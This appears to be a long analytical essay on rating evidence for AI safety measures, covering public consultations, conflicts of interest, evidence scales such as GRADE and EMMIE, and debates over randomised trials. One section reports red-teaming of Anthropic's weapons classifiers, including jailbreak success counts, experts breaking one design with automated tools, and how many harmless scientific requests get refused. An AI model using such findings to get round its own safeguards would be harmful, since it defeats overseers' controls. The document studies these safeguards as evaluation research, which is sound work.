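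Public support for a measure is not evidence that it reduces harm. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of US adults support independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. A government that required such reviews could expect public backing, but the survey did not test whether reviewers would find faults.

### When members of the public write the rules

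Many people who answer a poll have never thought about the question before. In a more demanding exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI model, which is a list of principles that a developer uses in training. Tech Policy Press describes this as an effort to capture the public's values. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers built the constitution from statements that both groups supported. They left out statements on questions that divided people, such as whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare.

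The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. Both models were for research only, but Anthropic later added a principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

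Using only the statements both groups liked avoids imposing one group's values on the other, but it leaves the hardest questions to the company. The participants voted on statements without discussing them, so the exercise was closer to a poll than a jury.

In deliberative polling, a method that Stanford researchers use, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The researchers compared them with control groups. Even a perfectly random sample as small as the Colorado group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The result estimates what the public would think after the same briefings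 and discussions, so whoever writes the briefings has considerable influence on it.

An old objection to consultations is that organisers hold them for show. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder and classed consultation as "tokenism", because participants can't ensure that anyone acts on what they say. AI companies have an obvious motive to consult for show, since a consultation is good publicity. Meta, for instance, worked with Stanford on a forum about chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Participants' answers may still be good evidence of what people value even if the consultation could not have changed any decision, but such a consultation can't make the decision more legitimate.

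Organisers can make the objection easier to answer by stating beforehand which decision is open and explaining afterwards which suggestions they rejected and why. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and adopted changes where the two disagreed. The consultation was more than symbolic, although OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt.

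### The people who know most and have most at stake

Developers know the most about their systems, and they also have the most to gain or lose from the rules. In Verasight's poll, 43 per cent of adults said that rules drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent said mainly to protect the public. But a regulator who ignored companies would miss facts that nobody else has.

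It is best to rely on developers for checkable facts and to give their value judgements no special weight. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has listed questions that the US Congress could make company staff answer under oath, such as how much computing power the models now in training use and whether the companies have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. These are questions of fact, and false answers would carry a penalty. Whether a lower risk of an epidemic justifies a three-month delay is a value judgement, on which a company is only one interested party among many.

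Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more belief, but it isn't always clear what that interest is. The Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This seems to go against their financial interest, but a slowdown that bound every company could also protect their companies from rivals that are gaining on them. Their call is some evidence that they take the danger seriously, but weak evidence about which kind of slowdown would be best.

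Employees can sometimes report what their company would rather hide. The AI Policy Institute polled voters on a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and 69 per cent supported it. The poll gave the supporters' argument that staff are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, and the opponents' argument that staff might leak trade secrets. Whistleblowers may have their own interests, such as shares in the company or a grudge against it, so an investigator should look for documents that confirm their account. Claims from people outside the industry need checking too, because auditors profit from compulsory audits and campaign groups raise money more easily when people are alarmed.

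Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only a little, because readers who know about it still can't tell how much to discount what they hear. Medicine has a firmer rule. Under principles the Guidelines International Network published in 2015, experts with a conflict may contribute to the discussion of a medical guideline, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide what it recommends. A panel on AI safeguards could work the same way. A developer's engineers would explain why a filter is hard to run on a certain product, then leave while others decided whether to require it.

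### People nobody can ask

Someone born in 2080 can't report a fact, predict a protest or consent to a rule made today. We can still be fairly confident that they will have basic interests such as being alive, healthy and free, even though we know nothing about their tastes. Young people's views are a poor substitute for the views of people not yet born. In the Fox News poll, 66 per cent of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, people under 30 were more worried about AI's development than people aged 60 and over.

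Some governments have instead appointed a guardian for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, whose job is to press public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Another approach is to ask living people to imagine themselves in the future. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan its future as if they were living in 2060. These groups gave more priority to difficult, slow projects than groups who spoke as themselves. The experiment shows that people's judgements change when they imagine living in the future, but these are still the judgements of people alive in 2015.

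A guardian who speaks for future people is therefore offering an argument, not testimony. One guardian could oppose fast AI development on behalf of people in 2080 because it might kill them, and another could support it because it might cure their diseases. Listeners have to judge the reasons, since those people can't say which guardian is right.

The polls also leave out many living people. Most of those above covered only Americans, but an epidemic that began with help from AI could kill people anywhere. Analysts can't interview everyone at risk, but they can count deaths in every country when they judge a safety measure.

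## How do existing rating systems combine these kinds of evidence?

A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard may have a small trial, a set of logs, a cost estimate and a few interviews. These address different questions and vary widely in quality. Criminologists and medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades and have developed several systems for rating their evidence. The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale scores a study's design. GRADE rates how certain an estimated effect is, and its Evidence to Decision framework sets out that effect alongside costs and people's views. EMMIE, made for crime prevention, rates five kinds of evidence separately.

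### Scoring the design

The Maryland scale comes from a 1997 report to the US Congress. Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues (1998), in *Preventing Crime*, summarise the report, which reviewed more than 500 evaluations of crime prevention. Each evaluation got a score from 1 to 5 for how well its design ruled out other explanations. Applied to the voice detectors at North Bank and its rivals, the levels would look like this:

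| Level | Design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares those with and without the measure at one time | Banks with a detector had fewer frauds this year than banks without one |
| 2 | Compares before and after, with no comparison group | Frauds at North Bank before and after it installed the detector |
| 3 | Compares before and after in a treated group and a comparison group | The same figures for North Bank and South Bank |
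| 4 | Does so for many units and controls for other differences | Twenty banks with detectors and twenty without, adjusted for size and customers' ages |
| 5 | Assigns the measure at random | A draw decides which of forty banks get a detector |

Sherman and colleagues then used the scores to reach verdicts on programmes. A programme "worked" if at least two evaluations at level 3 or above found that it succeeded and the findings seemed likely to hold in similar places (Case, Sutton and Greenhalgh, 2022, *Searching for context*). One such evaluation could make a programme "promising". One difference-in-differences study supports Google's new warning for people who search for child abuse material, so the warning might be promising by this rule. Most AI safety measures have no evaluation at level 3, so they get no verdict on this scale.

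*Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (Farrington, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2002) explains that the scale was meant to show scholars and officials that evaluations differ in quality. It does that well, and anyone can learn it in a few minutes. But it rates a study's design, which is only part of the study's quality. The comparison of North Bank with South Bank reaches level 3, although its four figures fit either 90 or 140 prevented frauds. The UK's What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, which still uses the scale, partly deals with this problem. Its *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) tells reviewers to score both the method and how well researchers carried it out.

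Counting successful studies also penalises measures tested only in small studies. Suppose four teams test an effective safeguard, each in a trial with a 28 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A trial the size of Active Site's would have that chance of detecting a doubling. The chance that at least two of the four trials succeed is only 31 per cent, so the safeguard will usually miss the standard for "works", even though all four trials scored 5 for design.

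### Moving certainty up and down

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) uses study design to set the starting point for a rating. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described the system in the British Medical Journal in 2008, and panels that write medical guidelines now use it widely. A panel rates the evidence for one outcome at a time, such as deaths or side effects, taking all the studies of that outcome together. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low, depending on how confident the panel is that the true effect is close to the estimate. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, which here include quasi-experiments, normally starts at low.

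The panel can then lower the rating, usually by one or two levels at a time, for five reasons:

- risk of bias (many people dropped out of one group)
- inconsistency (the studies disagree and nobody can explain why)
- indirectness (the people, measure or outcome differ from those of interest)
- imprecision (the confidence interval is wide)
- publication bias (studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed in a drawer)

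It can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases all make the effect look smaller, so that the true effect is probably bigger than the estimate.

The Active Site trial, for example, estimated how much AI helps novices complete laboratory work. The trial was randomised, so the rating starts at high. The confidence interval runs from a three-quarters drop in the success rate to more than a doubling, so a panel could take off two levels for imprecision, leaving low. The participants were mostly students using models from mid-2025, while the panel wants to know about attackers using current models, so it could take off another level for indirectness, leaving very low. A second panel might take off only one level for imprecision and finish at low, but both panels would have to give their reasons.

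A contrasting case is the *Magenta Book*'s example of a project that brings water to a village. If the share of households that spend over an hour a day fetching water fell from 80 to 5 per cent, the new share would be about a sixteenth of the old one. GRADE starts a before-and-after study at low, but it allows two extra levels for an effect that large if the study has no serious flaws, which would bring the rating to high. On the Maryland scale, the trial would score 5 and the village study 2. GRADE reverses their order because it takes account of what the studies found and how well they fit the question.

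When several outcomes are critical to a decision, the panel sets its overall certainty to the lowest rating among them. This keeps good evidence about a minor benefit from masking weak evidence about a major one. For AI safety, this rule would often produce an overall rating of "very low", because the most important outcome is usually a disaster that nobody has observed.

### From certainty to a recommendation

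A panel that knows how certain an effect is still has to decide what to recommend. The GRADE group published its Evidence to Decision framework in 2016 to structure that discussion. The framework is a table with a row for each criterion. For each one, the panel writes down its judgement, the research behind it and anything else it considered. A shortened version for North Bank might look like this:

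| Criterion | What the panel asks | North Bank's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | How serious is the harm? | 350 to 400 frauds expected in a year |
| Benefits and harms | How large are they, and how certain? | 90 to 140 fewer frauds and 3,000 honest callers cut off, with low certainty about the frauds |
| Values | Do people disagree about how much each outcome matters? | Some think a fraud 100 times as bad as a wrongly ended call, others ten times |
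| Resources | What does it cost, and is it worth it? | Software and staff time, against the losses avoided |
| Equity | Would some groups gain or lose more than others? | It may reject more callers who have speech impairments |
| Acceptability | Will the people affected accept it? | Some customers say they will close their accounts |
| Feasibility | Can people carry it out? | Staff switch it off at busy times |

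The panel then makes a strong or conditional recommendation, for or against, or says that either choice is reasonable. It might recommend the detector on condition that North Bank passes suspicious callers to staff instead of cutting them off. That would reduce the harm in the second row and probably the complaints in the sixth.

In this table, impact studies go in the row on benefits and harms, cost studies in the row on resources, and process evaluations in the row on feasibility. Stakeholder evidence goes in two rows, values and acceptability, so the panel keeps value judgements separate from predictions of resistance. The panel can use GRADE-CERQual to rate how far to trust evidence from interviews.

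The framework has no formula for combining the rows. Two panels could look at the same evidence and one approve the detector while the other rejects it, because the first cares more about fraud and the second about fairness to disabled callers. The framework can't settle that disagreement, but a reader can compare the panels' tables to find the row where it began.

### Keeping the answers separate

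The Maryland scale was partly a response to a shortage of impact studies. *Crime Prevention and What Works*, from OJJDP, the US Justice Department's office for juvenile crime, criticises much research of the period for describing programmes and how they operated without examining whether they reduced crime. By 2015, Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, three criminologists at University College London, thought that reviewers had overcorrected. Their paper *Introducing EMMIE* (2015) argues that existing scales concentrate on internal validity, while a police chief also needs to know how a measure works, where it works, how to run it and what it costs.

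Their system takes its name from those five dimensions: Effect, Mechanism, Moderators, Implementation and Economics. Security cameras in car parks illustrate mechanisms and moderators. Cameras might reduce theft through several mechanisms. Police might use the footage to catch thieves, thieves might be afraid of being filmed, or the sight of a camera might remind drivers to lock their cars. Moderators are the conditions that determine whether each mechanism works. Visibility is one, because hidden cameras can still help catch thieves but can't remind anyone to lock a car. An evaluator can test the first mechanism by counting how many thieves the police identified on film and prosecuted. If there were none, any fall in theft must have another cause.

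EMMIE rates the quality of evidence separately from what the evidence shows. Johnson and colleagues designed it for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies of a measure. They score the quality of each review from 0 to 4 on every dimension.

| Dimension | A review scores 0 if it | A review scores 4 if it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | pays too little attention to validity | covers at least five of six elements of validity, including a sound search for studies and checks for bias |
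| Mechanism | offers no theory of how the measure works | tests and refines a theory with data collected for the purpose |
| Moderators | ignores the conditions that may matter | states the expected conditions in advance and analyses data on them |
| Implementation | gives no account of it | documents expected fidelity and obstacles, and what others would need to repeat it |
| Economics | leaves out costs | estimates costs or benefits according to who bears or receives them |

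Johnson and colleagues advise against adding up the scores. A measure with scores of 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4 has the same total as one with 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, but there is no sound evidence that the first reduces crime. They recommend reporting the five scores separately so that readers can see which kind of evidence is weak. They also suggest that raters can apply a slightly modified EMMIE to single studies.

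The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, uses EMMIE in an online toolkit that summarises research on crime reduction. The College's *EMMIE Scale* defines the effect label "No overall change" as no evidence of a statistically significant impact, which confuses "no significant difference" with "no effect". A trial as inconclusive as Active Site's would get that label, though "effect unclear" would be more accurate.

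### What happened when people used EMMIE

The clearest result of using EMMIE has been to show how much evidence systematic reviews leave out. *How Strong is the Evidence-Base for Crime Reduction Professionals?* (Tompson, Belur and colleagues, 2021) rated 70 systematic reviews published between 1975 and 2015. The research team included all three of EMMIE's developers. The reviews reported on effect reasonably well, but evidence on the other four dimensions was largely absent. Case and colleagues found the same problem in six reviews of programmes for young offenders.

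The gaps differ between fields. *A scoping review of system-level mechanisms*, which used EMMIE to map research on keeping children out of care, found 161 studies with some evidence on mechanisms and moderators, 93 that covered implementation and only 37 that covered costs. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, so these figures measure only how often studies covered each topic.

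In *On the development and application of EMMIE*, its developers Thornton, Bowers and colleagues (2019) look back on using it to rate reviews and design new ones, then critique it and suggest refinements. Croci, Laycock and Chainey (2022) report that the team also proposed using EMMIE to design new policies, and they develop that idea for policies of all kinds in *A realistic approach to policy formulation*. Tompson notes another limit in slides published by the European Union's police training agency, where she says that a review can only be as good as the studies it draws on. A careful review of poor studies can therefore score well for its methods and still leave the reader unsure whether the measure works.

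Case and colleagues go further and conclude that only a full "realist" review can supply the missing context. They see EMMIE as a compromise between experimental evaluation and realist research, which studies what works for whom and in what circumstances. But their evidence shows only that the six reviews lacked the information needed for an EMMIE rating, and a realist reviewer would also have had to look for it elsewhere. Sidebottom and Tilley conclude, more practically, that filling the gaps will take new studies and a wider range of methods.

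For AI, a more important omission is that EMMIE has no dimension for what people think of a measure. Reviewers following the College of Policing's guidance consult practitioners about the conditions that matter and estimate how costs and benefits fall on different groups, but the guidance doesn't require them to find out whether those groups accept the result. AI safety measures often restrict many people to stop a few, so a sixth dimension for stakeholder views is worth adding.

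Researchers have begun to use EMMIE for rare and severe harms. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* is a map of research on protecting crowded places, and its plan is to record whether evidence exists on each EMMIE dimension. Attacks are rare, so evidence of effect may be scarce, but the map can still show that researchers know how to install a barrier and what it costs.

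### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful test of the extended framework because the company has published figures on both their effect and cost. These programs monitor conversations with Claude and stop answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

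*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two early versions of the safeguard. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a strict prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused many more ordinary requests than later versions did. The second, more practical version refused over 95 per cent of attempts to get round the safeguards in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the first version and the 0.38-point increase was measured on the second, so quoting the two figures together makes the safeguard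 look better tested than it was.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared an updated copy of the older design with three newer ones. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

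| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one if needed | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Newest, with a check inside the model first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

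Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the newest design. No attack got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give, though one got answers to more than five.

### How strong is the evidence of effect?

The rate of serious weaknesses in the second design was less than half the rate in the first, but the counts are small. Testers found 15 weaknesses in the two designs together, and the second design received 24.5 per cent of the queries. If the designs were equally strong, each weakness would have had a 24.5 per cent chance of turning up in the second one, so

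chance of 2 or fewer = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Two equally strong designs would produce a result at least this favourable to the second about one time in four. The newest design had one weakness and the oldest had 13, but equally strong designs would produce a result at least that favourable to the newest about 15 per cent of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had eight of the 21 weaknesses, when equal strength would predict about 12, and equally strong designs would produce eight or fewer only 4.5 per cent of the time. However, this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and it treats three different designs as one.

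The test conditions changed too. The oldest design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model had little effect on the comparison between the first two designs, because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the counts may understate how good the newer designs are. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. This gave testers less reason to report an attack that answered six, which counts as a serious weakness. Missing reports of this kind would make the newer designs look better than they are.

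The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort. A tester who sends 10,000 slight variations of a failed attack lowers the number of weaknesses found per query without testing much that is new. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the single weakness in the newest design took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of any design. This adds little evidence that the newest design is stronger, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single discovery even if the designs are equally strong.

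The third design gives the best reason for caution about the newest design's clean record. No tester in the reward programme got all eight answers from the third design either, but experts working outside the programme then found ways to do so, with substantial effort and automated tools. The newest design's record comes from the same kind of programme, and Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable attempt by outside experts to break the design.

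All these results compare one classifier with another. The automated test of the earlier version is better evidence of the value of having a classifier at all. In that test, the share of attempts that the model did not refuse fell from 86 per cent to under 5, and a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance or to differences in the attacks. A GRADE panel might have moderate certainty that the classifiers make detailed answers harder to get, after taking off a level because automated attacks don't adapt as people do. It would have no study from which to rate whether fewer people are harmed.

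### Mechanism, moderators and implementation

Cunningham and colleagues explain well how the newest design blocks an answer. A simple check called a linear probe reads the activity inside Claude as it writes, and so costs almost nothing extra. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the whole exchange. The system then combines their two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

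The researchers tested why this helps. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier could therefore each catch some attacks that the other missed, and together they did better than either alone. On EMMIE's scale, this part of the mechanism deserves a 4.

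There is much less evidence that blocking answers prevents attacks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable, detailed help at nearly every stage of the work, so a safeguard that blocks most answers should be enough to stop one. The theory is reasonable, but they did not test it. Someone Claude refuses might give up, find a textbook or download a model with no classifiers. An uplift trial with the classifiers on and off could test part of this.

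How well the safeguards work probably depends most on the attacker's skill, as the outside experts' success suggests. The kind of attack also matters. Two attacks of a type that had beaten the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent and 32.3 per cent, respectively. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor advice, though the difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack could do less damage. The results also depend on the model. The probe reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic has to fit and test a new probe for each new model.

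The evidence on implementation consists mostly of lessons learned. In one report from the test of the first prototype, a fault in the software around the classifier caused what looked like a complete success for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that such faults can defeat even a perfect classifier. They don't say how often faults occur in normal service, which of Anthropic's products run the classifiers, or which customers are exempt. An evaluator needs that information to work out how much of the potential harm the classifiers cover.

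### Costs and the people refused

The saving in computing is large, and simple arithmetic explains it:

cost per exchange = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

Suppose running the second check on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. In the third design, the first check took about a third as much and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. In the newest design, the first check takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent, for a total of about 0.055 units. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

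Their headline 40-fold saving is relative to the second design, which cost half as much again as the first. Compared with the first design, the saving is about 29-fold. If the first design added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, as the practical version did in 2025, the newest adds about 0.8 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different versions, and it leaves out the engineers, the testers' rewards and the time of users whom the system wrongly refuses.

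The newest design refused about a third less traffic than the older one in a like-for-like comparison, at 0.05 per cent against 0.073 per cent for Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older design. They also contrast the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, which suggests a fall of seven-eighths. Both intermediate designs refused less than the newest. The 0.05 per cent comes from Anthropic running the classifiers in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It counts everything the system flagged, including real attempts to get dangerous help, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is lower.

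The average refusal rate across all traffic reveals little about the people most likely to be refused. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 comes from a scientist with a legitimate question about a dangerous pathogen. If every flagged request were one of these, the system would refuse half of all such questions while refusing only 0.05 per cent of traffic. If nearly all the flagged requests came from attackers, the system would rarely refuse scientists' questions. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which gives some reason for concern. Cunningham and colleagues give no such rate for the finished system, and neither paper includes scientists' accounts of their experience.

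The table gives the whole profile, with approximate quality scores on EMMIE's 0-to-4 scales. Effect has no score because EMMIE's checklist for it applies to reviews of many studies.

| Dimension | What the evidence shows | What is missing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Detailed answers are much harder to get, and the newer designs are perhaps stronger than the older one | Harm averted, and independent replication | Not scored |
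| Mechanism | Two different checks catch more than either alone | Whether people who are refused give up or go elsewhere | 4 for blocking answers, 2 for preventing attacks |
| Moderators | Skilled attackers with automated tools broke an earlier design | Results for later models | 1 |
| Implementation | Faults in the surrounding software can defeat the classifiers | Coverage, exemptions and how often faults occur | 1 |
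| Economics | Computing costs are about 29 times lower than for the older design | Staff costs, users' lost time and who bears them | 1 |
| Stakeholder views | Nothing published in either paper | The views of scientists whom the system refuses | 0 |

The 2026 paper lacks independent replication because Anthropic ran the tests and employs everyone who wrote it. The paper thanks the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but it doesn't report what each found. Publishing those results, with the hours spent and the version tested, would be an easy improvement.

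The bottom row would also be fairly easy to fill, though harm averted will stay blank for much longer. Anthropic could draw 400 flagged exchanges at random, remove anything that identifies the user, and have outside biologists and chemists judge which were legitimate. This would estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within about 5 percentage points. Interviews with some of the affected scientists could then show whether a refusal delayed them by a minute or made them abandon a line of research.

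## Should one kind of evidence outrank the others?

The profile of Anthropic's classifiers gives a regulator six ratings but no overall verdict. An evidence hierarchy, which ranks study designs by how much trust their results deserve, offers a faster way to reach one. The regulator looks at the randomised trials first and turns to other studies only if there are none. Some medical guidance is this strict. *Down with the Hierarchies* (Stegenga, 2013) quotes a textbook that advises doctors to stop reading any study that "wasn't randomised" and go on to the next.

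The case for putting trials first has four premises:

1. To decide whether to adopt a measure, people need to know what it causes.
2. The main threat to that knowledge is bias, which pushes results in one direction however much data researchers collect.
3. Random assignment removes most bias.
4. A ranking fixed in advance stops people from picking whichever studies suit them.

If all four are true, evaluators should rank randomised trials above other evidence and keep to that order whatever the results.

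### Works there, works here

A regulator who requires a safeguard wants it to reduce harm, so it is hard to deny that decisions need causal claims. But a trial supports a narrower claim than the regulator needs. In an essay on randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us" (Cartwright, 2011, *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*). An ideal trial can prove the first claim, but only about the people in the trial. If both groups have the same mix of all other causes and the treated group does better, the treatment must have helped at least some people in that group.

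*Making your policy work for you* describes one of Cartwright's examples, a policy in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that gave mothers nutrition advice and extra food for their babies. A study found that this could improve the children's nutrition. The same policy failed in Bangladesh, probably because the advice went to mothers who could not act on it. Men there buy the household's food, and in many families mothers-in-law control how it is shared.

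An AI safeguard can fail in the same way. Human approval of an agent's actions might prevent accidents at a bank where reviewers have ten minutes for each request, but do nothing at a start-up where one tired engineer approves everything. To predict what would happen at the start-up, Cartwright would want to know that approval reliably tends to prevent accidents, that the start-up has what approval needs to work, and that nothing there will overwhelm its effect. Even a handful of trials can't establish all of this, because that requires understanding why the measure works.

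Repeating a trial in similar conditions helps less than one might expect. Deaton and Cartwright's *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits in any earlier month would have confirmed her belief.

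The best reply is *Better LATE Than Nothing*, by another economist, Imbens (2009). Suppose California is deciding whether to reduce class sizes and has a randomised trial from Tennessee, a regression discontinuity study from Israel and a study of natural variation in Connecticut. The Connecticut study fits California best, but the Tennessee trial gives the most credible estimate of the causal effect. Imbens would let all three change a policymaker's mind, by amounts that depend on how well each fits California and how credible its estimate is. He still holds that a trial is more reliable than any other design for a question it can answer.

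Deaton and Cartwright accept that results from laboratory experiments and most observational studies are no easier to apply to new settings than results from trials. So their objection doesn't show that any other design is generally better. It is a reason not to consider only trials, but Imbens doesn't do that either.

### Bias is only one kind of error

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, imagine an archer who misses by two feet to the left half the time and by two feet to the right the other half. The archer is unbiased, since the misses average out at zero, but never hits the target. A small trial can have the same weakness. A standard measure of error combines bias with the scatter of results:

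typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a trial of a scam warning has no bias and a standard error of 10 percentage points, while a comparison of two countries has a bias of 3 points and a standard error of 4. The typical error is 10 points for the trial and 5 for the comparison, so the comparison is more accurate even though it ranks lower.

Defenders of trials can answer that researchers can calculate a standard error but seldom know the size of a bias, and that more data reduces only the standard error. If both studies were 16 times as large, the typical error would be 2.5 points for the trial and 3.2 for the comparison. Bias is therefore the main threat in large studies but often not in small ones, and most AI trials with human participants are small.

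A ranking based only on whether researchers assigned a safeguard at random also leaves out differences in precision. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, compares a study in which each patient served as their own control with one that compared different patients. The first had nearly twice as much data, but the variance of its estimate was less than a thirtieth as large. An AI developer can use the same design by running an agent on identical tasks with and without a safeguard.

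### What a coin toss balances

The philosopher John Worrall doubts that random assignment does what its supporters promise. A coin toss will probably balance any one cause of the outcome, but there may be indefinitely many causes, so it could easily leave some of them unbalanced. Fuller (2018), in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, puts a number on this. If each of 14 independent causes has a 95 per cent chance of ending up roughly balanced, the chance that all of them do is

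0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

Worrall is right that perfect balance is unlikely, but a trial doesn't need it. The gap between the groups has two parts:

difference in outcomes = effect of the measure + net effect of all other imbalances

As Fuller argues, only the net contribution of the other causes matters, and separate imbalances partly cancel. Suppose 100 independent causes each shift the result up or down by about 0.1 percentage points. At least one will almost certainly fail Fuller's test of balance, but together they typically shift the result by √100 × 0.1 = 1 point, rather than the 10 points they would if they all pushed the same way. Senn points out that the standard error already allows for the remaining imbalance. Maziarz (2025), in *Does randomization assert the balance across trial arms*, also finds that Worrall's argument conflicts with statistical theory.

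A better objection is that bias can enter after random assignment, especially when people know which group they are in. Deaton and Cartwright point out that this sometimes favours observational studies, because the people in administrative records often don't know that anyone will study them. Google's users presumably didn't know that researchers would compare two search warnings, whereas everyone in the Active Site trial knew whether they had a chatbot. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met*, lists what a single trial needs to deserve the name "gold standard".

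Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose their own group. This is often the largest bias in a study, but evaluators have to check in each case whether it makes up most of the total bias.

### A rule that is hard to bend

The argument about cherry-picking is more about honesty than statistics. The Incidental Economist's *Methods* warns that allowing too much judgement gives an opening to "well-financed charlatans". That fear is reasonable in AI, where developers run many of the tests and choose which to publish. Deaton and Cartwright reject any general ranking of evidence, but they agree that randomised trials are valuable for persuading opponents who don't share one's assumptions. An outsider who distrusts a developer's choice of comparison group may still trust one chosen at random.

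However, people can also skew a trial's results. Stegenga describes a trial that GlaxoSmithKline began after smaller trials had suggested that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death. The company counted hospital stays and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, which probably diluted the drug's effect with many events the drug had not caused. It also enrolled unusually healthy people, whose heart attack rate was about 40 per cent of the rate in comparable patients. A strict hierarchy would still rank this trial above a careful observational study of the same danger. An AI developer could similarly assign its filter at random but test it only on the attacks it blocks best.

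Ranking trials above other evidence can reward developers for not running them. If only trials count as evidence, a developer that never tests whether its model helps novices make weapons can truthfully report that there is no evidence of danger.

Cherry-picking is harder when people commit to a rule before they see the results, then publish everything the rule covers. The rule could be a list of compulsory tests or a set of weights for several kinds of evidence. Preventing cherry-picking is a good reason to fix some rule in advance, but not a good reason to make that rule a ranking of study designs.

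### Knowing how a measure works

According to Stegenga's summary, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine needs both evidence that the treatment makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism that explains how. A trial can supply evidence of a difference without evidence of a mechanism. For example, losses might fall among agents with a new monitor even though its logs record no blocked actions.

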